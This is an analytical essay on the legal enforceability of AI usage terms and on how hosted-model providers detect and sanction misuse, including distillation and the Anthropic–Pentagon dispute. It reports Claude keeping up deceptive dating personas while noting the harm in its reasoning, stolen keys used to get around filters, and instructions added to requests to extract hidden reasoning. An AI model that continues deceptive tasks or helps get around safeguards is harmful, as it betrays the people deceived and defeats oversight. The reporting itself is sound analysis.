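In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), people downloaded free software from a page that mentioned the licence only further down, below the download button. The court held that they hadn't agreed to the licence. Many downloads of open-weight models look similar, because the licence is in a separate file that nobody has to open. Chae and colleagues point out that a usage policy is even weaker if the model card doesn't mention it, since the user may have had no notice of it.

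Hosted services rarely have this problem. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, examined 86 generative AI tools and found that every provider attached terms. A contract can evidently bind people who haven't read it. They cite a study in which only 0.2% of internet users clicked through to the terms, and a 2006 survey by Lemley, which found that every court that had considered clickwrap terms had enforced them.

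The dispute may still never reach a judge. Newman and Sawicki found that 51% of the terms required arbitration, a private procedure that rarely sets a public precedent. Many of these clauses exempt intellectual property disputes, so a developer could take a copying claim to court while its customers' complaints go to arbitration.

A developer that makes people accept the licence before they download the weights has a clickwrap contract with them, but not with anyone they pass the file to. Under the rule of privity, a contract can't impose duties on someone who isn't a party to it. An open-source licence doesn't normally need anyone's agreement, because it gives permission under an existing copyright, but a prohibition that isn't backed by copyright binds only the people who agree to it.

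### When copyright law overrides the contract

In the United States, copyright law is federal and contract law is made by the states, and federal law prevails when they conflict. Under the test in Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic, PBC* (2026), the Copyright Act displaces a state-law claim if the claim concerns the kind of material that copyright covers and asserts a right equivalent to one of copyright's exclusive rights. The material doesn't need to have a valid copyright. Copyright law could therefore block a contract that a developer wrote to make up for having no copyright in its model's outputs.

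Courts disagree about when a contractual promise is equivalent to copyright. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), Matthew Zeidenberg bought a telephone directory on CD-ROM under a licence that forbade commercial use, then sold access to the listings online. The appeals court in Chicago assumed that the listings had no copyright but enforced the licence, reasoning that a contract binds only the people who make it, while copyright binds everyone.

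The appeals court in New York was less willing to enforce such terms in *Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius, a lyrics website, accused Google of breaching its terms against commercial reproduction by displaying lyrics from its pages. Genius didn't own the copyright in the lyrics. The court held that a promise not to reproduce them was too much like copyright, so the claim failed.

*X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024) went further. X, the social network, sued a company that collects data from websites automatically, which X's terms prohibited. As Frankfurt Kurnit's *Blockbuster Ruling* explains, Judge William Alsup dismissed the contract claim because enforcing it would conflict with federal copyright law. This doctrine, conflict preemption, can defeat even claims that aren't equivalent to copyright claims. X had disclaimed ownership of its users' posts, but it wanted an owner's power to exclude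 others through standard terms imposed on everyone. The judge thought this would let X "entrench its own private copyright system". He distinguished contracts negotiated between sophisticated parties. X and Bright Data settled in June 2025, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

In a newer case, an AI company is opposing the enforcement of terms of use. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that the company had collected Reddit posts to train Claude in breach of Reddit's user agreement. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that Reddit's claims were really copyright claims. Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted* reports that Judge Trina Thompson disagreed on 30 March 2026 and sent the case back to state court. She found that the posts were the kind of material copyright covers, but that Reddit's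 agreement imposed duties beyond those of copyright.

Her ruling settled only which court should hear the case, and Anthropic has since repeated the argument in state court. Reddit and Anthropic debated it for almost two hours in August, according to Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026). Miller (2026), in *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit*, reports that the judge seemed receptive to Reddit's point about users' privacy but did not indicate how he would rule. The argument is awkward for Anthropic because its own terms forbid customers to train competing models on Claude's answers. Anthropic may legally argue both sides in different cases, but Variant expects its opponents to quote its words against it.

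These cases are less of a threat to a clause against harassment. To win, a developer would have to prove that the user harassed somebody, which no copyright claim requires, and copyright law has no policy of protecting harassment. Variant also cites Guy Rub's 2017 review of four decades of decisions as evidence that contract claims usually survive the equivalence test. Henderson and Lemley themselves expect responsible-use clauses to do better than bans on competition. A narrow clause probably has the best chance, because courts tend to read unclear standard terms against the company that wrote them. A court can decide much more easily whether someone made a sexual image of a real person without consent than whether someone caused "harm".

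### Laws on hacking and trade secrets

Developers could also try three other bodies of law, but these mostly concern how someone gained access to a model. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking technical locks that protect copyrighted works. If neither a model's weights nor its outputs have copyright, a filter or login page in front of them isn't protecting a copyrighted work. Using someone else's password also may not count as breaking a lock. In a 2004 case that Variant describes, a competitor used a third party's password to enter an advertising database, and the court dismissed the claim because the password had worked as intended.

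The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, forbids access to a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had used his valid login to look up a number plate for money. The Supreme Court held that he hadn't broken this law, because he was entitled to use the database, even if not for that purpose. By the same reasoning, a customer who uses a hosted model for a forbidden purpose doesn't break it either. The law may apply to someone who returns through fake accounts after a ban, and companies have sued people who used stolen access to hosted models. But a private claimant must show at least $5,000 in losses, and courts disagree about what counts as a loss. Someone who runs downloaded weights is using their own computer, so the law doesn't apply.

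Trade secret law protects information that a company keeps secret, so it can't protect published weights. The weights of a hosted model may well be secret, but customers see only its answers, and the law allows people to work out a secret by studying a product they obtained fairly. A column from the law firm Troutman (2025) reports that courts have held that breaking terms of service doesn't turn such study into "an improper means". Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* argues for the opposite result when someone knowingly breaks a term they accepted. Trade secret law also doesn't cover someone who uses a model to write abusive messages, because that person hasn't learned any of the developer's secrets.

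### Conditions and promises

Even if a court found that copyright protects model weights, the developer would still have to show that a user had infringed the copyright and not merely broken a promise. A licence condition limits the permission to copy, so a user who ignores it is copying without permission. If the term is only a promise, the user still has permission to copy, and the developer can sue only for breach of contract.

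Robert Jacobsen gave away software for controlling model trains under a licence that let people copy and change the files provided that they credited the authors and described their changes. A company used some of the files in its own product without doing so. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), the appeals court held that these terms were conditions, so the company could be liable for copyright infringement. This mattered to Jacobsen because he charged nothing for the software and would have had trouble proving a financial loss.

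*MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) had the opposite result. Blizzard's terms for the online game World of Warcraft prohibited bots, which play the game automatically. The court held that players who used a bot broke a promise but didn't infringe copyright. A breach is infringement only if it involves something copyright controls, such as copying or distributing the work. Otherwise, a software company could turn any behaviour it disliked into copyright infringement by prohibiting it in its terms.

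A ban on harassment looks more like Blizzard's ban on bots in World of Warcraft. Running a model copies its weights into the computer's memory, and running the game copies it into memory too, so a developer's argument that each forbidden use makes an unlicensed copy would apply equally to Blizzard's ban. A flow-down clause, which requires people who share the model to pass on its licence, looks more like Jacobsen's terms because it governs how people distribute copies. So even if the copyright is valid, a developer might find the flow-down clause easier to enforce than the ban on harassment.

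The remedies are very different:

| | Infringement, after breaking a condition | Breach of contract, after breaking a promise |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the developer can sue | Anyone who copies without permission | Only people who agreed to the terms |
| Money | Losses and the infringer's profits, or up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement if the developer registered the copyright in time | The developer's own losses |
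| Court orders | An order to stop, and possibly to destroy copies | An order to stop is possible, but courts usually prefer to award money |

An American developer would also need to apply to the Copyright Office before suing for infringement, and the Office would ask whether a human created the weights.

Contract damages look especially weak for responsible-use clauses. A reader commenting on *Discussing Lemley and Henderson's "The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions"*, a post on the Indian law blog SpicyIP, points out that damages are likely to be zero because the misuse usually harms someone other than the developer. Without a loss of the right kind, the claim itself may fail. X lost to Bright Data partly because it couldn't show such a loss, and the judge wrote that a "breach of contract without damage is not actionable". A developer could claim the cost of investigating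 the misuse, or damage to its reputation, but would need evidence of that loss.

### One clause and four people

Suppose a developer forbids people to use its model for harassment, and offers the model both as a hosted service and as a download. Alice ticked "I agree" when she opened an account on the hosted service. Ben ticked the same box before he downloaded the weights. Carol downloaded a copy that a stranger had re-uploaded without any licence. David has never used the model, but Alice sent him abusive messages she had generated with it about a former colleague. All four now post such messages online.

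| Person | If the weights have no copyright | If the weights have copyright |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | The contract probably binds her | The same, because she never copies the weights |
| Ben | The contract probably binds him | He may also be an infringer, but only if the ban is a condition |
| Carol | She has promised nothing | She may be an infringer if she has no valid licence |
| David | He has promised nothing | The same, because he copied only messages |

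The developer has a decent contract claim against Alice, but it would gain little from suing her when it can close her account. Ben's promise is much the same as hers, but the developer can't cut off his access. It can end his licence without going to court, and a California law requires some developers to do so when a licensee disables the hidden labels on AI-generated media. But if Ben ignores this, the developer has to find out who he is and sue him.

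Carol's position depends most on whether copyright protects model weights. If it doesn't, she can run the file as she likes, and a letter from the developer wouldn't change this, because ignoring a contract doesn't count as accepting it. She needs a licence to copy the file if the weights are protected, even though she never saw one. She could try to rely on the developer's public licence, but then she would have to accept its conditions. The stranger who re-uploaded the file may have broken a flow-down clause, so the developer might have a claim against the stranger instead.

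The developer cannot enforce the terms against David, because it has no copyright in the messages and no contract with him. The colleague is better placed, since she may be able to sue all four for harassment or defamation, whatever any licence says. Public authorities can also act without relying on the licence, as San Francisco's city attorney did by suing "undressing" websites under state law.

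### Has any developer sued?

Henderson and Lemley found no developer that had gone to court over a responsible-use term, and none appears to have done so since. Developers have started to sue over other terms, however. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool for doctors, sued its competitor Pathway Medical, accusing it of tricking the tool into revealing its system prompt, the hidden instructions that guide its answers. OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) combines a claim for breach of contract with claims under hacking, copyright and trade secret laws.

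The case could have tested several of these questions, but it ended without answering them. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), the suit was over once another company, Doximity, had bought Pathway. OpenEvidence settled with a second competitor, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025). That left a suit against Doximity, which asked the judge to dismiss it and accused OpenEvidence of using the courts to stifle competition, according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* (2025). Variant's analysis, from the second half of 2026, describes the case as still testing whether this kind of extraction breaks trade secret law.

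Anthropic made a much bigger accusation in February 2026, when it said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, had broken its terms by using thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains*, 2026). They allegedly used Claude's answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation. Variant still treats a lawsuit over this as hypothetical. It thinks Anthropic could win an American judgment against such companies but would rarely be able to collect.

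Negotiated contracts avoid some of these difficulties because both sides have plainly agreed, but the parties can still disagree about what they agreed to. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* describes a dispute between Fastcase, a supplier of legal data, and its customer Alexi, which used the data in an AI product. Fastcase says the licence didn't allow this use, and Alexi says the parties never meant to exclude it. Fastcase ended the licence and sued, and Alexi then asked the court for an emergency order to restore the arrangement. A developer whose weights are already on the customer's computer can't create the same urgency by ending the licence, because the customer can keep running the model.

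### The United Kingdom and the European Union

Developers may have a better claim to copyright in Britain. British law protects some computer-generated works that have no human author, and treats the person who made the necessary arrangements as the author. A company that trained a model could argue that it made those arrangements, but it would still have to persuade a court that a file of weights is a literary work or another protected type of work. The government has also consulted on abolishing the rule on computer-generated works.

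EU copyright law protects only an author's own intellectual creation, so weights face roughly the same objection as in the United States. The EU also has a separate database right, which protects investment rather than creativity. But it covers investment in collecting existing data, not in creating new data, and training arguably creates the weights.

European law is more favorable to contractual restrictions. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the EU's highest court considered an airline whose website terms prohibited the automated collection of flight data. It held that if neither copyright nor the special database right protects a database, the EU's database rules don't stop its owner from restricting its use by contract. The result is almost the reverse of *X Corp. v. Bright Data*, although national law may still limit such contracts.

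The EU's trade secrets directive also lets people study a product they lawfully possess only if no valid duty forbids it, so a ban on reverse engineering may have more legal force there. *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude* (Jenkins, 2026) connects Anthropic's complaint with this directive and with the EU's Digital Markets Act, which restrains very large platforms. Consumers have some protection against unfair standard terms in both places, but a court is very unlikely to find a ban on harassment unfair. Neither system solves the developer's problem with David, because in Europe, too, a contract generally can't impose duties on people who aren't party to it.

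### Which terms deserve enforcement?

The sharpest dispute is over bans on using a model's outputs to train competitors. Henderson and Lemley see "a certain hypocrisy" in companies that train on the public's data, call that fair use, and then forbid others to do the same with their models' outputs. They also worry that enforcing these bans would concentrate power in a few companies. Training on another model's answers is much cheaper than starting from scratch, so it helps smaller firms catch up.

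Such a ban may also break competition law. In 2024 a court allowed a case to proceed against LinkedIn, which allegedly gave potential rivals access to its data only if they promised not to compete. But a challenger would have to show that the ban harms competition overall, which Variant thinks could be hard to prove against one AI company among many. If the developer relied on copyright, the user could argue copyright misuse, a defence that suspends a copyright while the owner uses it to suppress competition. But in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, a trial court rejected this defence because ROSS hadn't shown that Thomson Reuters was using its copyrights to suppress competition.

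Developers have reasonable arguments for these terms. Besides OpenAI's worry about copies without safeguards, they can point out that they pay for the training that a distiller gets cheaply. Even companies accused of distillation want some control over their own models. Moonshot, which denies distilling Claude to build its Kimi K3 model, released K3 in July 2026 under a licence that requires large businesses selling access to the model to make a separate deal with Moonshot.

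Variant suggests looking separately at how someone gets the answers and what they do with them. Rules against fake accounts and shared passwords are about conduct, so copyright law is unlikely to override them, and it is hard to argue that fraud serves the public interest. A ban on training with answers that a customer honestly paid for is much easier to challenge. This distinction seems sensible, although a company that wants to stop distillation will care more about the ban on training than the rules on access.

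Bans on reverse engineering affect researchers as well as competitors, because finding a model's flaws may require probing it in ways the terms prohibit. American courts are divided on such bans for ordinary software. The court in *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003) enforced one, and the court in *Vault v. Quaid* (1988) refused to. One reason Henderson and Lemley give for not enforcing restrictive terms is that they discourage good-faith research. Chae and colleagues reply that clear policies can help researchers know what they may do, and that restrictions can be limited to a few dangerous uses. Their reply works only if developers include an exception for research in their terms.

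A court's refusal to enforce a bad term may not be enough to protect researchers. Newman and Sawicki cite evidence that void terms still deter people, and they suggest penalties for companies that overuse them, though they write mostly about terms that limit users' legal rights.

*Shadow Derivatives* proposes that judges look more closely at some AI contracts without striking them all down. A judge would first ask whether the contract gives the company exclusive control over something that copyright law deliberately leaves free, such as what a model has learned. If it doesn't, the judge would enforce it as usual. If it does, the judge would ask whether the customer could see and value what it was giving up, and whether enforcement would defeat the purpose of leaving that knowledge free. The essay is mainly about who benefits from a customer's data, but the test also works quite well for use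 conditions. A judge applying it would enforce a ban on harassment as usual but look more closely at a ban on training competitors.

Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI are unacceptable than leave it to each company's terms. They accept that this gives developers fewer tools against misuse in the meantime. But a statute against harassment would apply to Carol and David too, although neither agreed to any terms.

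## How do companies enforce their rules on hosted models?

A company that hosts its own model rarely needs to go to court, because it can close the account of anyone who breaks its rules. Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, but many of them probably belonged to a much smaller number of people and firms, some of whom moved to other accounts.

### From sign-up to sanction

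Suppose a man opens a Claude account to write phishing emails, which trick people into giving up their passwords. Anthropic's first chance to stop him is at sign-up. It lists creating an account from an unsupported location as a reason for a ban, but it doesn't check everyone's identity. A copy of its help page in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* shows that in April 2026 it was introducing identity checks for "a few use cases". Its systems can also trigger a request for proof of identity later, if an account shows signs of resale or use from an unsupported country.

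Once he starts typing, classifiers check the conversation. These programs are trained to recognise particular kinds of text or images, and some can block an answer immediately. According to Anthropic's usage policy, a block doesn't by itself mean the user broke a rule. Other systems look for irregular activity in account data. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) identifies user reports as another source of leads.

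Staff investigate some cases themselves. Anthropic may then warn the man, slow down or limit his use, or suspend or close his account. The policy doesn't require a warning first. If he loses the account, he can still log in to appeal or download his data.

OpenAI documents roughly the same steps in less detail:

| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on access | Excludes some regions and owners; sometimes checks identity | Excludes some countries; approves some business customers in advance |
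| Automated detection | Classifiers, matching of known images, account data | Automated monitoring |
| Human review | Safeguards and threat intelligence teams | Manual monitoring and investigations |
| Sanctions | Warning, slower or limited use, suspension, closure | Loss of access or "other penalties" |
| Appeal | Yes | Yes |

Both companies also report sexual material involving children to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares files with a database of known images, and 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new images. Few other rules have a database of known violations to match against.

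### How many accounts do they close?

Anthropic (2026) publishes its totals every six months. Together with the editions for late 2024, early 2025 and late 2025, they show a sudden jump:

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 |

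Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. Misuse may have grown, or Anthropic may have become better at finding fake accounts. The totals don't separate fraud from signing up in the wrong country. Bans for serious misuse may be a very small part of the totals. For a study of hacking, Anthropic drew on 832 accounts it had banned under its cyber rules in the year to March 2026.

Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, equal to about 11% of the number of appeals, up from 3% in the previous half-year. It may have become hastier in banning users, or more willing to admit mistakes. The 11% isn't an error rate for all bans, because most banned users never appeal and Anthropic decides the appeals itself.

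### What the misuse reports contain

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so they aren't representative.

A studio in China built more than 20 dating apps and used Claude to play most of the partners on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 fake personas talked to at least 25,000 real people. Anthropic forbids bots that pretend to be human, but each conversation looked like ordinary role-play and revealed neither the deception nor how the apps made money. Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. In a few of them, it identified the harm in its written reasoning but continued.

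Another group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. Anthropic cut off the group's access to Claude by closing its accounts, but the group had already taken the records.

The biology cases are more ambiguous. Two research projects used Claude to study or redesign toxins, apparently to develop medicines, though the same work could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic's biological classifier allowed most of this work because the company designed it to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts for breaking its rules on supported regions. The company could determine the researchers' location much more easily than how they would eventually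 use the toxins.

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI reported in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, one from Russia and one from Iran. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the Russian group ran a fake research centre in Latin America whose local employees apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The group used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the resulting claims spread far enough to draw official denials.

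The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under their names. The earliest article OpenAI found dates from July 2025, over a year before the report. If the operators already used ChatGPT for that article, OpenAI took a long time to stop them.

The Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that in most cases OpenAI didn't see them use its models to make campaign material. The reports still gave OpenAI an unusual view of the operation, and Huo's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) explains that they revealed information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

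### How much do the companies miss?

Nobody can tell from these reports how many violations went undetected. Anthropic found no malicious use of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, except in one case of copying. The safeguards on those models may have worked, or misuse may have been harder to detect.

The makers of fast-acting fentanyl also reported no violations from their own monitoring, until the FDA asked for insurance claims, which showed thousands of them. Hosted models have no obvious equivalent of those claims, because only the host has a full record of what people asked. Outsiders do see some of the consequences. For example, Microsoft publicly described one of the Russian espionage group's methods in July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report. But the victim of a phishing email usually can't tell whether a model wrote it, let alone which one.

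### How banned users carry on

The simplest way around a ban is to open another account. Anthropic forbids this, but to enforce the rule it has to recognise the same user behind a new email address and payment card. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian influence operation that the company had written about in October 2024. A year later, OpenAI found the operation using its models again. The operators also made videos with other companies' tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that people may use several models at different stages of an operation, so each company may see only part of it. Anthropic and OpenAI both share some of their findings with others in the industry.

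Resellers are a bigger problem. They buy access to a model, or obtain it with fake accounts, and sell it on, so the host sees the reseller's account and not the person who wrote the request. Anthropic traced a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, to an account that more than a dozen unrelated customers were using through a reseller. The account sent tens of thousands of messages in a few days. Closing it would cut off all the customers, including any who had done nothing wrong, and each could go to another reseller.

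Criminals also steal API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software to the host. One hacker in Anthropic's report used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. This activity at first looks to the host like the legitimate customer's.

Limits on data retention make investigations harder. Some business customers arrange for the host not to keep their conversations, which is reasonable for a hospital or a law firm. A classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but investigators can't later connect 300 fake reviews that each looked harmless alone. Anthropic reports that researchers linked to hostile states abused such arrangements. It now considers some retention necessary for safe access to its models in biology, along with checks on users and their institutions.

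Some rules, such as Anthropic's requirement that a human review loan decisions, have no safeguard. Anthropic could ask a bank for records of its reviews, but its public policy doesn't describe routine inspections. In practice, the host relies on the customer's honesty or on someone complaining.

### OpenAI's approval rule for intermediaries

Since 20 November 2026, any company that gives others direct access to OpenAI's models has needed OpenAI's approval. The rule is aimed at services such as model routers, which pass each request to one of many models. A company that only uses an OpenAI model inside its own app doesn't need approval. An approved intermediary must apply protections that meet OpenAI's standards, look into suspected misuse, deal with problems and keep enforcement consistent across its services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access*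 (2026).

The Chinese column *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (DoNews, 2026) explains that when many people share one API key, OpenAI sees a single caller and can only penalize them all together. Intermediaries can instead attach a code called a SafetyID to each end user, which lets OpenAI tell users apart without learning who they are. The column also predicts that a user banned by one intermediary will lose access through the others. How well that works will depend on how intermediaries link a person's accounts, since a code that reveals no identity can't link them by itself.

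The column's main example is b.ai, a service founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun. According to Huxiu, which also published the column, b.ai has more than two million users and lets them log in with a blockchain account and pay anonymously. It may have to change substantially or give up OpenAI's models. Huxiu also reports that some resellers use pools of accounts to charge 5 to 30 per cent of the official price, so the rule protects OpenAI's income as well as its safeguards.

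OpenAI makes intermediaries check on customers it can't see, much as a drug company certifies pharmacies under a REMS. OpenAI has one advantage over a drug company, which is that every request still passes through its computers, where its own filters can block it. The maker of isotretinoin has no part in the conversation at the pharmacy counter.

A certified pharmacist must get an authorisation for each isotretinoin prescription, based on a recent pregnancy test. Under its rule, OpenAI approves the intermediary, but its published terms don't require similar evidence for each user or request. Pharmacists also have licences to lose and professional duties that don't come from the drug company, and routers usually have neither.

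An unapproved reseller can open thousands of accounts that look like ordinary customers, whereas an uncertified pharmacy can't easily get a wholesale supply by posing as a patient. The rule will therefore probably work best on established intermediaries, which want a lasting relationship with OpenAI. Because the rule is OpenAI's own, the company can also relax or abandon the approval process whenever it likes, as it did with its registration of apps in 2022. The FDA, by contrast, can penalise a drug manufacturer that neglects its REMS.

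### Copying a model through its answers

Fake accounts and resellers are also how companies copy models on a large scale. In January 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which its terms forbade. It didn't publish the evidence. Anthropic made similar accusations against three Chinese companies in February 2026, and in September it said it had since stopped campaigns by seven. It gave figures for five of them:

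| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Anthropic attributes these campaigns to the companies "with high confidence", but it competes with them, and outsiders can't examine most of its evidence. Not all of the exchanges were training examples; Zhipu, for instance, used many to clean up material it had already collected.

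Much of the copying targeted Claude's reasoning, the working that a model writes out before it answers, which is more useful for training than the answer alone. Alibaba allegedly made Claude include its reasoning in replies by adding an instruction to each request, and trained its Qwen models on the results. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company to collect such conversations itself.

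According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek went further by secretly forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude and passing off its answers as their own models' work. One person, who Anthropic thinks worked with the Chinese military, asked Moonshot's Kimi model to analyse surveillance footage of a man in Chengdu, and Moonshot forwarded the request to Claude. Anthropic's policy forbids such surveillance, but the user did not know that Claude was handling the request and so can hardly have agreed to Anthropic's terms.

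Banning accounts did little to stop a determined company. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, the company quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to link suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them so that it can act against them together. It has also trained classifiers to recognise copying, and it has Claude summarise its reasoning, which makes the copied material less valuable. On its Fable 5.1 model, new accounts also can't edit earlier parts of a conversation, which is a common way to extract hidden reasoning.

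There is some evidence that technical measures work better than bans. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable but gave up when the model's safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu could still get useful training material elsewhere. It then turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model because its staff thought their safeguards were weaker.

OpenAI has also tightened its terms. Its November policy extends them to people who prepare training material for somebody else's model, even if they never train one themselves. To enforce this, OpenAI still has to find out where the material went.

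### Microsoft's suit over stolen access

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia, accusing them of stealing API keys from customers of its Azure OpenAI Service, which sells access to OpenAI's models. They allegedly built software that used the keys to get around the service's filters, then sold this access to others, who made harmful images with the image generator DALL-E. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the group relied on. In February 2025 Microsoft named four of the defendants, who were in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

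The images broke Microsoft's rules on acceptable use, but its case didn't depend on those rules. Microsoft sued under federal laws on hacking, technical locks, trademarks and racketeering, and under Virginia law for trespass and interference with its business. The hacking claim depended on the group's use of stolen keys to enter a service it had no right to enter. If a paying customer had made the same images, Microsoft would probably have had no hacking claim and been limited to closing the account.

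## Can a developer hold a government to its conditions?

A developer can refuse to sell on a government's terms, but it has little power to enforce its own terms after a sale. In 2026 the US Department of Defense excluded Anthropic from its supply chain after the company refused to drop two limits on the use of Claude. Two federal courts, applying different statutes, have since disagreed about whether the department acted lawfully.

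### The two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute arose. The department used Claude Gov, a group of models for national security customers, under looser rules than those for the public. By January 2026 those looser rules allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

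In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, one of the department's platforms. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

It objected to surveillance because it thought AI made new kinds possible that existing law was not written to address. On autonomous warfare, it argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. A better model might remove the objection about reliability, but it would probably strengthen the one about surveillance.

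On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to all suppliers in a memorandum ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. The memorandum is an internal instruction, not a statute, so a later secretary could withdraw it. For now, it is a procurement rule against the kind of condition that Anthropic wanted to keep.

### "Any lawful use" and a named prohibition

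Suppose the department lawfully buys location records on millions of Americans and asks Claude to compile a profile of each person. Under an "any lawful use" clause, Anthropic could object only if the profiling itself were illegal. A clause that prohibits mass surveillance of Americans would let it object either way.

An "any lawful use" clause therefore adds almost nothing to the legal limits a government already faces. What it permits also changes with the law. If Congress relaxed the rules on surveillance, the contract would permit more without anyone renegotiating it, whereas a prohibition on a specific use would remain until both sides agreed to change it.

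Somebody has to interpret a named prohibition, which can be difficult. It isn't obvious how many people's records make surveillance "mass", or whether a weapon is autonomous if a soldier has ten seconds to cancel its attack. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, said that Anthropic had offered in December 2025 to consider exceptions, but that the department would have to call the company in real time to get one. Michael described this as a demand for an approval role in military operations. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role beyond its usage policy. Still, an officer who needs an answer within minutes would have good reason to dislike having to call the company for it.

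Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised its concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "safety theater" in an internal memo. As a competitor, Amodei isn't a neutral judge. The January instruction also applies to Google and other suppliers if they want new contracts. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

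### From an ultimatum to a ban

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise the department would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Hegseth also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

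Amodei refused on 26 February, in a public statement that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. The government then took several measures in quick succession:

- On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of Defense.
- About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".
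- On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.
- A few days later, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The negotiations hadn't quite ended. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

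Anthropic estimated that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the dispute. The government could threaten Anthropic's sales to everyone else, whereas an ordinary customer who loses an account can only go elsewhere.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes:

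| | District court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the department, by two votes to one |
| Statute | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
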